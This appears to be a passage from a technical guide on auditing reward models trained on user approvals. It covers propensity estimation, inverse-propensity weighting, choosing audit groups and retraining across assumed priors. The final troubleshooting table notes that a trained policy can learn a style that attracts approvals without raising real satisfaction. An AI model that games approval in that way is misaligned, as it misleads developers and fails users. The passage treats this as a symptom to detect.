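The developer can use the same ratings to estimate each type's propensity, by dividing its approval rate by its audited value. In the biased log, type B's propensity would be about 3.2 to 5.1 times type A's, allowing for chance in both the ratings and the approvals. If propensity were constant, the ratio would be 1.

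In the original log, the estimated ratio would be about 1, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.3. The audit could therefore miss a 20% difference in propensity. Most of this uncertainty comes from the ratings of type B, so additional ratings should go to type B first.

Medical researchers can do something similar when they have test results as well as diagnoses. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses data on people with both health records and laboratory assays. Among participants with a recorded diagnosis or a positive assay, it estimates how the chance of a recorded diagnosis varies from person to person. The paper points out that when this chance varies, ranking people by their chance of having a recorded diagnosis can differ from ranking them by their chance of having the disease.

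Once the propensities are known, the developer can fix the proxy AUC by weighting each approval by the inverse of its propensity, much as Kumagai and colleagues do in training. In the biased log, the correct ranking then scores 0.625 again and the reversed one 0.375. The developer can use these weights to compare later reward models on the same log without another audit.

The ratings also measure the AUC directly, because they include dissatisfied users. In the example, 400 ratings estimate it with a margin of about 3.7 points, slightly smaller than the 4.3 points from 600 held-out approvals. The estimate from ratings also doesn't require propensity to be constant.

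#### Choosing the types

Real outputs don't come in two types, so the developer has to choose the groups. The groups should cover the features most likely to affect approval, such as a friendly tone, length, topic and refusals. Rare features need their own groups. In Han and colleagues' baseline chatbot at Meta, 0.72% of responses contained "bye", so 200 randomly chosen responses would include only one or two. The highest-scoring outputs should also have a group, because a policy trained on the scores will produce more outputs like them.

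Each added group of 200 increases the cost and the expected number of false alarms. With 20 groups, about one would fall outside its 95% margin by chance even if every prediction were right. The developer should therefore collect new ratings for any group that falls outside its margin before changing the model.

The nonresponse and dishonest answers discussed earlier can bias this audit too. They matter most when they differ between types. If satisfied and dissatisfied users of type A reply equally often, but dissatisfied users of type B close the tab without replying, type B will look better than it is. After training a policy, the developer should repeat the audit on its outputs, since the first audit covered only what the old model wrote.

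### Retraining across the range of priors

When the class prior remains uncertain, the developer can train the reward model several times, assuming values of the prior that span the plausible range, and see which conclusions change. Using the same data split and random seed for each run ensures that the differences come from the assumed prior. Repeating one of the runs with other seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

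The original log alone is consistent with any share from 0.03 to 0.667. An audit with 200 ratings of each type narrows the range to 0.56 to 0.64. The last two rows assume log-odds rewards, β = 1 and a starting model that writes both types equally often.

| Conclusion | Log alone | Log and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Type A scores higher than type B | Always true | Always true |
| Type B fails a filter that requires 50% satisfaction | Always true | Always true |
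| Type A passes a filter that requires 70% satisfaction | True only above 0.467 | Always true |
| After training, the policy writes type A at least 90% of the time | True only from 0.5 upwards | Always true |
| Factor by which training multiplies the odds of type A | From 3.1 to no limit | From about 13 to 51 |

A developer could report the first two conclusions without an audit but would need one for the next two. Even after the audit, the strength of the reward remains uncertain by a factor of almost four. If that uncertainty matters, the developer could use probabilities as rewards, because the gap between the two types then varies only from 0.56 to 0.64.

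This analysis doesn't cover uncertainty about propensity. In the biased log, type B scores higher than type A at every possible value of the assumed share, from 0.021 to 0.875. The developer would conclude that this ranking is robust, even though the ranking is wrong.

To avoid this, the developer should also vary the ratio between the propensities. Without an audit, the developer cannot know the order if that ratio could exceed 1.33, the limit worked out earlier. Type A comes first across the whole audited range of 3.2 to 5.1.

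### Symptoms, causes and tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy exceeds 100% on training data and is much lower on held-out data | The model has memorised the approvals | Stop training earlier and compare proxy accuracy on held-out data |
| Accuracy falls as the number of approvals grows | The unlabeled set lacks the approved outputs | Put them back in their natural proportion and retrain |
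| Some scores keep rising throughout training | The assumed share is too high, or a small group has many approvals by chance | Retrain with a lower share, and check the group's approval rate on held-out data |
| The ranking is good, but the filter passes or rejects almost everything | The assumed share or the threshold is wrong | Audit each type and see if predictions are off by the same factor |
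| The correct order is uncertain, and proxy AUC is below 0.5 | The model ranks outputs badly, or users approve some kinds more readily | Audit the types that the model ranks highest and lowest |
| Predictions are too high for some types and too low for others | Propensity varies, or the approvals and unlabeled outputs come from different policies | Compare their dates, then divide approval rates by audited values |
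| Approvals rise after policy training, but audited satisfaction does not | The policy has learned a style that draws approvals | Audit the new policy's outputs, with separate groups for features that have become more common |
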